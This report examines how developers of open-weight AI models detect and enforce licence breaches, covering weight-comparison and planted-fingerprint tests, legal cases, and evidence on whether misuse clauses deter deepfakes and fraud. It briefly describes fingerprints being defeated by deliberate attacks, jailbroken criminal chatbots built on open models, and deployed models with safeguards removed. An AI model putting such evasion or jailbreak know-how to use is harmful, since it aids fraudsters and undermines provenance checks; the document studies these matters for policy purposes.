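A tester who can download the suspect's weights has better evidence. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's file, where a full download might take 15 gigabytes. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so it can compare them number by number. A quantized copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 0.998 for similarity with the original, whereas an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. In a small test on 15 models from Hugging Face whose makers had documented their origins, the tool identified all 13 parents it should have found and reported no false ones. It can also estimate how much of each parent went into a merged model.

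Weight comparison can't detect distillation, because a model that learned only from another model's answers contains none of its weights. This makes LG's ban on using EXAONE to train competing models harder to enforce. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) offers a statistical test that estimates how likely the observed evidence would be if the suspect model had not learned from the protected model's outputs.

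### Planting a secret response

A developer can also prepare for detection before release by planting a fingerprint, which means training or editing the model so that a secret prompt produces a fixed, unlikely response. A prompt about lighthouses might always produce the word "marmalade". If the developer later types the prompt into a suspected product and gets that response, the product probably runs on a copy. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, stresses that unrelated models must almost never produce the response, and lists fine-tuning, quantization, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and merging as changes a fingerprint should survive.

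Recent methods do fairly well against these changes. The fingerprints in *FPEdit* (2025) survived 8-bit and 4-bit quantization almost perfectly, and their ordinary-sounding prompts are harder for a product's owner to filter out. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints after further training on two other datasets. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports that, after light fine-tuning, its fingerprint still appeared in response to 87 to 99 per cent of test questions in its chosen field and never outside that field.

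The developer has to plant the fingerprint before releasing the weights, so Cohere cannot add one to copies of Command A that people already have. A developer that reveals the prompt that triggers the fingerprint in a public dispute also gives others a chance to block it or train the response away.

### False accusations and deliberate evasion

How much fine-tuning affects a test depends on what the test measures. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several methods and finds that scores based directly on the weights fall clearly for some fine-tuned models, while scores from the paper's own method stay close to their maximum for all of them. However, most of these results concern ordinary changes that people make to improve or shrink a model. The tests by Nikolić and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both assume that the suspect model's owner isn't trying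 to defeat them. Bin Adil and Aamir note that deliberate attacks have already beaten fingerprints that researchers thought were robust. The tests are therefore likely to detect a business that hasn't read the licence, but may well miss a fraudster who knows about them.

False matches can also lead to unwarranted legal accusations against legitimate open-source developers, as *AttnDiff* (2026) warns. Even a low error rate can produce many false matches when most of the models tested are unrelated to the licensed one. Suppose Cohere tests 1,000 business chatbots, of which ten run on Command A. At the error rates from the 770 pairs, it would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about ten of the other 990. A match would then be slightly more likely to be false than true. It would justify a polite letter or a second test by another method, but would be weak grounds for a lawsuit.

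Checking one model against many possible parents causes a similar problem. If each comparison has a 1 per cent chance of a false match and the errors are independent, a model with no parent has a 63 per cent chance of matching at least one of 100 candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that false positives build up in this way when a single match is enough to flag a model. Its method combines the evidence from all the candidates, and its performance stays stable as their number grows.

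### A public product and a private scam

Finding a copy of the model is only one step in detecting a breach. The table shows what an outsider can examine in four situations and what the developer would still have to establish.

| Situation | What an outsider can examine | What remains to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A bank runs its public chatbot on Command A | The chatbot's answers | That Cohere has not sold the bank a licence |
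| Someone posts a fine-tuned EXAONE model under another name | The weights | Who posted it, and whether they accepted LG's terms |
| Engineers at a company use Mistral Large 2 for their daily work | Nothing, unless an employee talks | Which model they use, and for what |
| A gang writes phishing emails with Falcon 3 | The emails | Who wrote them, and with which model |

Detection works best for the public chatbot because Cohere can easily check whether it has sold the bank a licence. If the chatbot ran on Devstral 2, Mistral would also have to know that the bank's revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month, which is easy to find out for a bank but harder for a private start-up. If it ran on Falcon 180B, a match would not show a breach, because TII allows such chatbots and restricts only shared hosting.

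None of the tests of descent described here would work on the phishing gang's model, because each needs either the model's weights or its answers to chosen questions, and the gang provides neither. A developer could try to make its model leave a statistical mark in everything it writes, but whoever runs the weights usually controls the software that picks the words and can switch off a mark added at that stage. Cohere's list of people who submitted its form wouldn't identify the gang either, since every download contains the same files and the gang may have used someone else's copy.

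But some harmful uses are public, and the tests work as well on those as on the bank. A website that sells fake restaurant reviews has to advertise, and its customers can type in whatever they like. If the reviews came from Command A, Cohere could buy a few, ask the service some carefully chosen questions, and have reasonable evidence that the website was breaking the acceptable use policy's ban on false reviews.

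## What happens when a licence is broken

Suppose Cohere concludes from buying fake reviews and asking its questions that the website runs on Command A. It can write to the owner, ask other companies to take the site down, or sue. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that some model developers had suspended accounts on their own services, but none had sought damages or an injunction under its terms, although users regularly broke them. Douyin won a judgment that year over the use of its model, but it relied on unfair competition law, not a licence.

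Henderson and Lemley think developers probably had good reason not to enforce their licence terms, because a court might not uphold them. If Cohere sued the review site and lost because copyright doesn't protect weights, every other user of Command A would learn that the licence was weaker than it looked. Sending the site a letter would cost little and avoid a ruling.

### Mistral and the leaked miqu model

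In January 2024 a Hugging Face user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of a model named miqu-1-70b, and an anonymous user linked to them on the message board 4chan the same day. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, people who tried the model found that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, on most tests. After they began to speculate about its origin, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, retrained from Meta's Llama 2, and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it.

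VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mensch also commented on the Hugging Face page, where he suggested that the poster "might consider attribution" but did not demand its removal.

Mistral was better placed to act than most licensors. It knew which customer was responsible, the customer had presumably agreed to written terms, and the leaked copy carried a watermark that would have helped prove its origin. But the model was already out of date, and Mistral would have had trouble claiming sole ownership of weights it had retrained from Meta's. Mensch's comment doesn't rule out a private settlement with the customer. People who had downloaded miqu kept it, though, and his public reaction gave them little reason to stop using it.

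### Meta's takedown notices over LLaMA

Meta tried harder to contain its own leak a year earlier. On 24 February 2023 it offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a link to the complete files appeared on 4chan about a week later, and that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. People who got the model this way had not accepted the licence.

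Meta responded with takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that protects a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if the site promptly removes material when the owner complains, even without a court order. One notice, dated 20 March 2023, concerned llama-dl, a GitHub project that helped people download LLaMA. Meta alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made of the project infringed to the same extent. GitHub's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) records that the site therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Without the notice, Meta would have had to identify and sue hundreds of people one by one.

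The weakness of takedown notices is that they assert copyright, which weights may not have. Someone whose page is removed can send a counter-notice, and the site can then restore the page unless the complainant sues within about two weeks. If Meta had sued, it would have had to prove its copyright. So takedown notices work best against people who don't want to contest them, which probably includes most hobbyists.

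The notices didn't undo the leak, because the 4chan link used BitTorrent, in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single host could remove it. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complaining that Meta had vetted applicants too lightly and that the full model had appeared online within days (Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The next month Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

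Meta still sends such demands. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the open-source project Heretic received a legal notice over its derivatives of Llama models and removed them from the repositories it controlled.

Cohere, LG, TII and Mistral could all send similar notices. Mistral's would be the simplest, because its Research License requires anyone who shares the model to include the licence text, and it is easy to see when the text is missing. Cohere would have to be more selective, since its licence lets people share Command A for non-commercial purposes and gives them 30 days to correct a mistake. A notice to Hugging Face would not stop a bank's chatbot that was already running on the weights, or a phishing gang using them privately.

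### Kimi K2.5 inside Cursor's coding model

Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Its announcement didn't mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer known as Fynn noticed an internal name containing "kimi-k2p5" in the responses from Cursor's API and posted it on X. Moonshot staff then tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into word pieces, and found it identical to Kimi's, according to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*

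Cursor confirmed that it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi technology. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a vice president, Lee Robinson, who said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing work. Cursor's own training accounted for the rest.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence. According to *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, the licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its interface. Cursor's reported revenue of over $2 billion a year is roughly $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue limit. Mistral's Modified MIT licence for Devstral 2 sets the same monthly revenue limit, but a company that exceeds it loses all its rights under the licence, whereas Moonshot's licence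 only requires credit.

Cursor may not have broken the licence, despite the revenue figure. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Moonshot said it had authorised the use through a commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. A separate agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, but it is unclear from Moonshot's statement whether this one also removed the duty to give credit.

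Moonshot's public response, as quoted by the investor Tunguz, was friendly: "This is the open model ecosystem we love to support." Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about the origins of future models. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, is also based on Kimi K2.5, and press coverage such as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* named the base model from the start.

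Publicity got Moonshot its credit within days, but that depended on some luck and on the kind of company involved. Fynn found the connection because Cursor had left the name of the base model in its system. Cursor also had a reputation to protect, unlike a website that sells fake restaurant reviews, because its customers are programmers who care where a model comes from and could take their business elsewhere.

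### A free-software licence in court: Entr'Ouvert v. Orange

Free software developers have gone much further than model developers in enforcing their licences, and courts have backed them, as the US appeals court did in Jacobsen's dispute over model-railway code. A French case is more relevant to the licences discussed here, because French law governs Mistral's Research License, which sends disputes to the Paris courts.

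Entr'Ouvert, a cooperative owned by its 19 employees, wrote Lasso, a software library that lets people log in once and use several online services. Companies can use Lasso free of charge under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), or pay for a commercial licence if they can't meet the GPL's conditions. The main condition is that anyone who distributes a program based on Lasso must license the whole program free of charge under the GPL and make its source code available.

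The telecoms company Orange built Lasso into a platform that it sold to the French state for Mon service public, a website for dealing with government offices. *Entre'Ouvert vs ORANGE* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2024) describes a quote that Entr'Ouvert had given for the same project in January 2005. The quote stated that the planned use was incompatible with the GPL, so Orange could hardly claim that it didn't know.

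In April 2011 Entr'Ouvert used a French procedure called *saisie-contrefaçon*, which lets a copyright owner collect evidence on a suspected infringer's premises. Entr'Ouvert obtained source code from Orange's headquarters and sued a few days later. In 2013 the court appointed an expert, who reported in October 2017 and complained that Orange had resisted handing over the platform's code.

The first two courts rejected the infringement claim. They reasoned that the GPL was a contract between Orange and Entr'Ouvert, so Entr'Ouvert could only sue for breach of contract. However, in 2021 the appeal court ordered Orange to pay €150,000 for parasitism, the French civil wrong of profiting from another business's work and investment without paying for it.

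In October 2022 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the ruling on infringement. It pointed out that a copyright owner who could sue only in contract would lose two protections that EU law guarantees. The owner could not have infringing goods and equipment seized as evidence, and would normally recover only losses the parties could have foreseen. A copyright owner may therefore sue for infringement even when the infringer has also broken a contract.

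The case went back to the appeal court, which ruled for Entr'Ouvert on 14 February 2024. It found that Orange had broken four articles of the GPL and had failed to credit Entr'Ouvert as the author. It awarded €500,000 for economic losses, €150,000 for Orange's profits and €150,000 for moral harm. Entr'Ouvert had asked for €4 million in damages, five times the amount awarded. DLA Piper (2024) adds that Orange also had to pay €60,000 towards legal costs. The dispute lasted 13 years, which Interoperable Europe's *Entre'Ouvert v/s Orange, or David v/s Goliath* (2024) attributes to an attempt at mediation and several appeals.

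### What Entr'Ouvert had that a model developer lacks

Orange argued that Entr'Ouvert's Lasso software was not original enough for copyright, and the Cour d'appel de Paris required Entr'Ouvert to prove that it was. Two Entr'Ouvert programmers described choices they had made and pointed to the lines of code that contained them. The court looked for a personal effort that went beyond applying an automatic logic. Mistral would struggle to show this for Mistral Large 2, because its weights came from an automatic training process.

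Without copyright, Mistral would also lose the right to seize evidence. This matters most for breaches that outsiders can't see, such as engineers at a company using Mistral Large 2 for their daily work. Mistral could still ask a French court to order an investigation to support a contract claim, but not a seizure of the company's equipment.

The parasitism award may be more useful to Mistral than the larger sums because it did not depend on Entr'Ouvert winning on copyright. The appeal court made the award in the same judgment that rejected the infringement claim. A company that built a paid product on Mistral Large 2 without a commercial licence would arguably also be profiting from another business's investment. Lasso was free to download, as Mistral's weights are, and the court still held Orange liable. This is only an analogy, though, and a French court might treat weights differently.

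Entr'Ouvert also benefited from the kind of rule Orange broke. The GPL doesn't restrict running a program in private. Its duties begin when somebody passes the program on, which usually leaves a trace. Orange argued that it had only provided a service to the government, not distributed Lasso, but the court held that selling and delivering the platform was distribution. The portal was also very visible, with ten million accounts in 2014. By contrast, LG and Mistral forbid some uses that never leave a company's own computers, and phishing emails reveal little about the model that wrote them.

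Finally, Entr'Ouvert could put a figure on its loss, and Orange could afford to pay. Entr'Ouvert had offered Orange a company-wide licence for €3 million in 2004 and a licence for current projects for €250,000 in 2010. The court relied on such offers to show that Orange would have owed a royalty. Mistral and Cohere also sell commercial licences, so a court could estimate what a bank should have paid for a licence.

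It is harder to put a price on a developer's losses from misuse. If a gang uses Command A to defraud pensioners, the pensioners lose the money. Cohere might lose some reputation, which is hard to prove and harder to value. Cohere could ask for an injunction, but it would first have to find the gang, which is already breaking the criminal law and is unlikely to obey a civil court. A developer would therefore spend years and a good deal of money on a case that mainly protects other people, against a defendant who probably can't pay.

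### San Francisco sues without a licence

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turn photographs of clothed women and girls into fake nude images. The sites had received over 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to his *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024). The city traces the sites to open-source image models that people had trained further on pornography. SFist's *SF City Attorney Sues the Websites That Are Cranking Out AI Deepfake* (2024) reports that Karun Tilak, one of the city's lawyers, named Stable Diffusion as the model behind several of them.

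Stable Diffusion's licence forbade various harmful uses, and the operators had very likely broken it. The city sued under section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code rather than relying on the licence. Section 17200 prohibits any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practice and allows a city attorney to sue on behalf of the public. A business that breaks another law also violates this section. The city cited state and federal laws against non-consensual intimate images and, for seven of the defendants, laws against obscene and sexual images of children.

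By relying on public law, the city avoided most of the obstacles a licensor would face. It didn't need to own the model, show that the operators had accepted any terms, or show a financial loss. It also didn't need to prove which model each site used, because the offence lies in the images. It asked for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

The city also asked for orders against companies the sites depended on, including web hosts, payment processors, login services and the registrars that sell web addresses. These companies are easier to find than the sites' operators. Several operators were abroad or unknown, and Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told Fortune (2024) that Chiu therefore faced "an uphill battle". But she thought that if the defendants ignored the case, the city could win by default and use such orders to shut the sites.

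Some of the sites told users to get consent from the people in the pictures, but the city alleges that they accepted any image without checking. One site that claimed to require consent invited visitors to "See Anybody Nude for FREE".

The first settlement came in mid-2025, when Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on operating such sites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). By then ten sites were offline or blocked in California, partly because some registrars had cooperated voluntarily. The city had also identified several operators it had first sued as unknown persons.

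Progress after that was slower. In *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026), the city attorney, Chiu, counts two settlements and 11 closed sites. Eighteen months after the case began, he expected default judgments against three more defendants, and his office was still trying to serve court papers on another. Some of the sites may still be available outside California. Chiu was surprised that nobody had sued these operators before. His office started investigating after two of his lawyers read an article about teenage victims, so public enforcement also depends on somebody deciding to act.

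Closing a website does not remove the model behind it. The city acknowledges in its complaint that older and altered versions of image models keep circulating even after their makers add safeguards to new releases. Someone who runs an altered version of Stable Diffusion at home can still make the images. The laws on intimate images apply if that person shares them, but no host or payment company could stop the model from running.

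In July 2026 Chiu sent letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps in their stores that could produce such images, as TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026) reports. According to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026), he gave them 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers, and he focused on the payments that Apple and Google handle for these apps.

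## Whether licence terms deter misuse

Licence terms can matter even without lawsuits if people choose to obey them, and companies have more reason to do so than fraudsters. The evidence on companies mostly concerns commercial terms, so it does not necessarily apply to misuse clauses.

### Companies that check the terms

Many companies scan their software for licences they can't accept. AboutCode, an open-source project, runs a database that helps scanners recognise licence texts. The database lists LG Management Development Institute's licence for EXAONE 4.0 as "Non-Commercial" and gives it an identifier that a scanner can report. Wind River, a US software company, has a similar catalogue, which includes the older version 1.1 of the LG licence and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, which covers a popular image generator.

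A licence scanner can flag EXAONE in a company's product before release if the engineer who copied in the model also copied its licence file. That file often gets lost along the way, and the scanner may then find nothing. The catalogue entries for these licences show that somebody thought them worth recognising, but not that any company dropped a model because of them.

Separate commercial agreements are better evidence on whether licence terms deter misuse. In 2025, two companies announced agreements with LG for uses of EXAONE that its public licence forbids. FriendliAI (2025), which runs models for other businesses, announced in July that it would offer EXAONE 4.0 through an API in partnership with LG. Nota AI (2025), which compresses models to run on small devices, announced an agreement in December to use EXAONE in products for transport and industrial safety.

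These companies might have wanted an agreement anyway, since a partnership also brings technical help and publicity. The case of Invoke, a small company that sells image-generation software, is stronger evidence that the licence itself led to an agreement. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* (2025) record that Black Forest Labs licensed the Flux model to Invoke, and that customers on commercial plans may use it only through Invoke's hosted service. Invoke could have downloaded the same weights free of charge. The chip maker Nvidia also respects the distinction between commercial and non-commercial use. Its *FLUX.1-dev* page describes the model as ready for non-commercial use and refers anyone who wants commercial terms to Black Forest Labs.

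### What download figures can tell

If licences put companies off, restricted models might have fewer users. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) found that the most downloaded and most liked models on Hugging Face mostly have permissive licences. However, it counts any licence that allows both research and commercial use as permissive, including the Meta Llama and Google Gemma licences, which both prohibit a list of harmful uses. The finding is therefore evidence about non-commercial terms but not about misuse clauses.

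*The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found the most activity in repositories with permissive licences, less in those with restrictive licences and least in those with none. This is only a correlation. Developers who bother to choose a licence probably also write better documentation and answer more questions, which would attract users whatever the licence said. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) counted 2,998 models for writing software under Apache 2.0 and 622 under MIT, but these counts show which licences developers choose and don't measure whether users avoid models with restrictive ones.

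A non-commercial term doesn't put everyone off, since the page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]* showed about 620,000 downloads in a month, though the count doesn't separate hobbyists from companies. LG AI Research seems to have thought that its restrictions put users off, as it gave "openness and adoption" as the reason for moving K-EXAONE 2.0 to Apache 2.0 in July 2026.

### Deepfakes from restricted image models

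The largest body of evidence on misuse concerns deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) covers every model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024 on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Nearly all of these models were meant to produce photorealistic images of a particular person. There were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads. Most were small add-ons that adapt a general image model, and some took as few as 20 photographs of the person to make.

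Hawkins and colleagues then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They left out rarely used variants and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. They classed 29 per cent of the Flux variants and 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants as deepfake models. Of the deepfake models, 96 per cent depicted women.

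The study doesn't discuss the licences of the underlying models, but both model families came with rules against abuse. Stable Diffusion's RAIL licence forbids harassment, among other things. The page for Flux.1 [dev] prohibits creating "non-consensual nudity", and the model's licence forbids commercial use. These rules didn't stop people from making deepfake models in large numbers.

The figures aren't counts of licence breaches, though. A non-sexual fake portrait of a film star may break no rule in the Flux terms, and uploaders tagged only 14.5 per cent of the Celebrity models "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they can't say what people made with the models. They also searched for the word "Flux" in model names, which would catch variants of any Flux model, whatever its licence. They looked only at public models, so they missed any that people trained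 and kept private.

### Comparing models with and without a ban

There might have been even more deepfakes without the licence bans, so a fair test needs some models that lack them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides data for such a test, although it wasn't designed to test licences. It records whether the licences of ten popular families of open-weight video models mentioned non-consensual intimate imagery. Five did, including those of Stable Video Diffusion and HunyuanVideo, and five didn't, including that of Alibaba's Wan 2.x.

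Kamachee and colleagues also counted how often each model family turned up in searches of sexual and ordinary forums on Reddit. If the bans worked, the five families that have them should account for a smaller share of the sexual results than of the ordinary ones. Together they account for 59 per cent of the sexual results and 56 per cent of the ordinary ones, so these counts show no sign of deterrence.

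On Civitai and a site that archives its models, the families with a ban account for 31 per cent of the sexual results and 42 per cent of the ordinary ones. That gap comes entirely from Wan 2.x, which dominates both sites. Without Wan, the families with a ban have 81 per cent of the sexual results and 71 per cent of the ordinary ones. Ten families are too few to settle anything, and the licences forbid only non-consensual content, for which sexual content is an imperfect stand-in.

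Stable Diffusion offers a cleaner comparison because its successive versions all had RAIL licences but different training data. Its developer, Stability AI, filtered adult images out of the data for version 2. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 variants of version 1 tagged as sexual, 186 of version 2 and 19,015 of the later SDXL, which Stability AI appears to have trained on adult images again. The licence hardly changed, so it can't explain these differences.

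Data filtering may not explain the whole drop in sexual variants either. The ratio of sexual to ordinary variants fell from 0.49 to 0.20 between versions 1 and 2, a much smaller drop than in the raw count. People made far fewer variants of any kind for version 2, perhaps partly because it was bad at sexual images. Still, changing the model visibly altered what people did with it, and no comparable effect is on record for a change in licence wording.

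### Criminal chatbots and exposed servers

Criminals also sell chatbots for writing phishing emails and malware. The first well-known one, WormGPT, appeared in 2023 and was built on GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two successors that the security company Cato Networks found on a criminal forum, one running on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and the other on Grok, which xAI hosts. Such tools typically cost €60 to €100 a month, and some sellers offer a private installation for €5,000.

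GPT-J and Mixtral both came under Apache 2.0, which has no misuse clause. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) also lists Mistral's models among those without such clauses. The people who built the two chatbots on open weights therefore didn't breach a licence by using them for crime, so the chatbots aren't examples of a licence failing. They do show that a criminal who wants to avoid breaching a licence can easily find a capable model whose licence doesn't ban misuse. Only the Grok version depended on a company that could cut it off, and even there Cato's researcher expected a game of cat and mouse.

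SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* (2026) reports that over 293 days, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 computers in 130 countries running open models that anyone on the internet could reach. A significant share of the models were versions of Llama, Gemma and others, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). The researchers could read the operators' standing instructions to the model in about a quarter of cases, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harm. They also found hundreds of models without their original safeguards.

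The terms for Llama and Gemma both forbid fraud and harassment, so some of these operators were probably in breach. But instructions that "could" enable harm don't prove that harm occurred, and the 7.5 per cent figure covers all the models together, including those with no misuse clause. Meta pointed to its protection tools and responsible use guide when asked how people should report abuse of its models, and declined to answer questions about developers' responsibilities.

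| Base model | Terms on harmful use | Reported misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | RAIL licence, bans several harmful uses | Deepfake models, sexual images of real people |
| Flux.1 [dev] | Bans non-consensual nudity and commercial use | Deepfake models, though the count covers all Flux models |
| Wan 2.x | No mention of non-consensual imagery | Largest share of sexual video models on Civitai and its archive |
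| GPT-J | Apache 2.0, no misuse clause | The original WormGPT |
| Mixtral | Apache 2.0, no misuse clause | A later WormGPT |
| Llama, Gemma | Custom terms that ban fraud, harassment and more | Some of the exposed servers, number unknown |

### What a breach costs a firm and a fraudster

Economists often model deterrence by comparing what a person gains by breaking a rule with what they can expect to lose. For a licence, the expected loss is the chance that the developer detects the breach, times the chance that it then makes a claim, times the sum it could recover. In a hypothetical example, a small software company sells banks a chatbot that runs on Command A without Cohere's permission, saving a €100,000 licence fee. In the same example, an anonymous fraudster makes €20,000 by using the model to write phishing emails.

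| Illustrative figures | Software company | Anonymous fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Cohere detects the breach and identifies the user | 40% | 0.1% |
| Chance that Cohere then makes a claim | 5% | 5% |
| Sum that Cohere could recover | €400,000 | €1,000 |
| Expected loss | €8,000 | €0.05 |
| Gain from the breach | €100,000 | €20,000 |

The low chance of a claim weakens deterrence for the software company. Cohere can test the company's public product, and the company has money to pay damages, but developers have been unwilling to sue over their licences. With the other figures unchanged, the company's expected loss would exceed its gain only if Cohere pursued more than 62 per cent of the breaches it detected.

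By this calculation the company should ignore the licence, yet firms like Invoke sign agreements. One likely reason is that customers, as well as Cohere, may discover a breach. A bank that buys the chatbot may ask which model it uses and scan it for licences. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this loses the company a €1.5 million contract, the expected loss rises by €150,000 and the breach is no longer profitable, even if Cohere never finds out.

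Permissively licensed alternatives also reduce what a company gains by breaking a licence. If the company can switch to an Apache-licensed model for €5,000 in extra engineering, using Command A without permission saves it only €5,000, and even an expected loss of €8,000 would deter it. So a non-commercial term can push businesses towards other models without much enforcement, as long as good alternatives exist.

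Either the fraudster's lack of money or the small chance of identifying him would be enough to stop the licence from deterring him. If Cohere were certain to find him and make a claim, he would still lose only €1,000 against a gain of €20,000. If he had €500,000 in the bank and Cohere always made a claim, the tiny chance of identifying him would reduce his expected loss to €500. Criminal law has an advantage because a prison sentence doesn't depend on his savings, though the police also have to find him.

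The fraudster can also switch models, probably with no loss, so a slight deterrent might be enough to move him from Command A to Mixtral. Cohere could then fairly claim that its licence had kept a fraudster off its model, but his victims would receive the same emails.

### Norms, hosts and careless users

Defenders of misuse clauses can argue that, even if the clauses don't stop determined criminals, they establish what counts as acceptable, so that decent people follow them without any threat. Some people do take the terms seriously. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of how language models represent truth, names the licence of each model it used, limits itself to non-commercial research, and warns readers not to apply one model family's obligations to another. But this is weak evidence that the terms deter misuse, because researchers who write such notes were unlikely to commit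 fraud anyway.

The effect of rules on makers of deepfake models is harder to judge. Hawkins and colleagues found that some makers asked users not to create or publish sexual images but described no measures to prevent it. They also suspect that other makers hid a sexual purpose to comply with the websites' terms. If so, the terms changed how those models were described but probably not how they were used.

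A licence can also give a website grounds to remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its staff cited a clause in the licence of the underlying software and concluded that people were using the model for political purposes. The licence made a difference, but it was used to suppress what may have been satire.

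Websites usually don't need the licence, because they have their own rules. Hugging Face's rules forbid publishing content without the consent of the people it depicts, but Hawkins and colleagues still found nearly 200 deepfake models there. Kamachee and colleagues report that Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 after new regulation and pressure from payment companies. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months.

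Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, followed this kind of migration across eight websites. They found 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for uses the sites prohibit or restrict, including lawful adult content. About 12 per cent were still available elsewhere after their original site had banned them. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules, large numbers of these models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. The number of new ones on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The study doesn't show how many banned models disappeared completely, so removals may have been more effective than these figures suggest.

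The strongest argument for modest measures is that they may deter careless or unskilled users. Kamachee and colleagues point out that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, who may give up when something becomes difficult. They compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though determined users could still find the material.

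The piracy comparison supports filtering training data and removing models from popular sites because both make misuse harder, which a licence term does not. A teenager who uses a "nudify" website never sees the licence of the model behind it, so a ban in that licence can't deter them. It might influence a hobbyist who downloads the weights directly, particularly if the page shows the rules first. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, a sibling of Flux.1 [dev], requires people to accept the licence and acknowledge an acceptable use policy before they can download the files.

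### Data that would show an effect

Breaches are hard to count. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking compliance with use restrictions "severely lacking", because software scanners can detect a licensed model in a product but not how people use it. To measure deterrence, researchers have to compare groups that have different licence terms but are otherwise as similar as possible.

Companies' own records would be the best evidence of whether licence terms deter them. A firm could log each time its licence scanner flagged a non-commercial model, and whether the team removed the model, bought a licence or carried on. Researchers could also survey company lawyers about which models they had rejected in the past year and why. Relicensing allows a further test, because the terms change while the weights stay the same. TII moved Falcon-40B from a royalty licence to Apache 2.0, so researchers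 could check whether its commercial applications then grew faster than those of a similar model whose terms didn't change.

With little extra work, researchers could use the survey of exposed servers to help test whether licence terms deter misuse. They could compare the share of harmful instructions on servers running Llama or Gemma with the share on servers running Mistral or Alibaba models that have no misuse clause, after allowing for model size and quality. If both shares were near 7.5 per cent, a strong deterrent effect would look unlikely. A clear gap would be encouraging but not conclusive, because people who care about rules may prefer certain models.

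An experiment would deal with that problem. A site such as Hugging Face could show a random half of the people who request a model a short, plain list of forbidden uses before the download, and show the other half the usual page. It could then compare the models that each group later published. This would measure only how displaying the terms affects public behaviour.

None of these comparisons would show whether total harm fell. If harmful instructions were rarer on Llama servers, the people sending them might have moved to Mixtral. To rule this out, researchers would need figures on victims, such as reports of fraud or fake intimate images, and the effect of one developer's licence would almost certainly be too small to detect in those figures.

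### What the terms cost safety researchers and small firms

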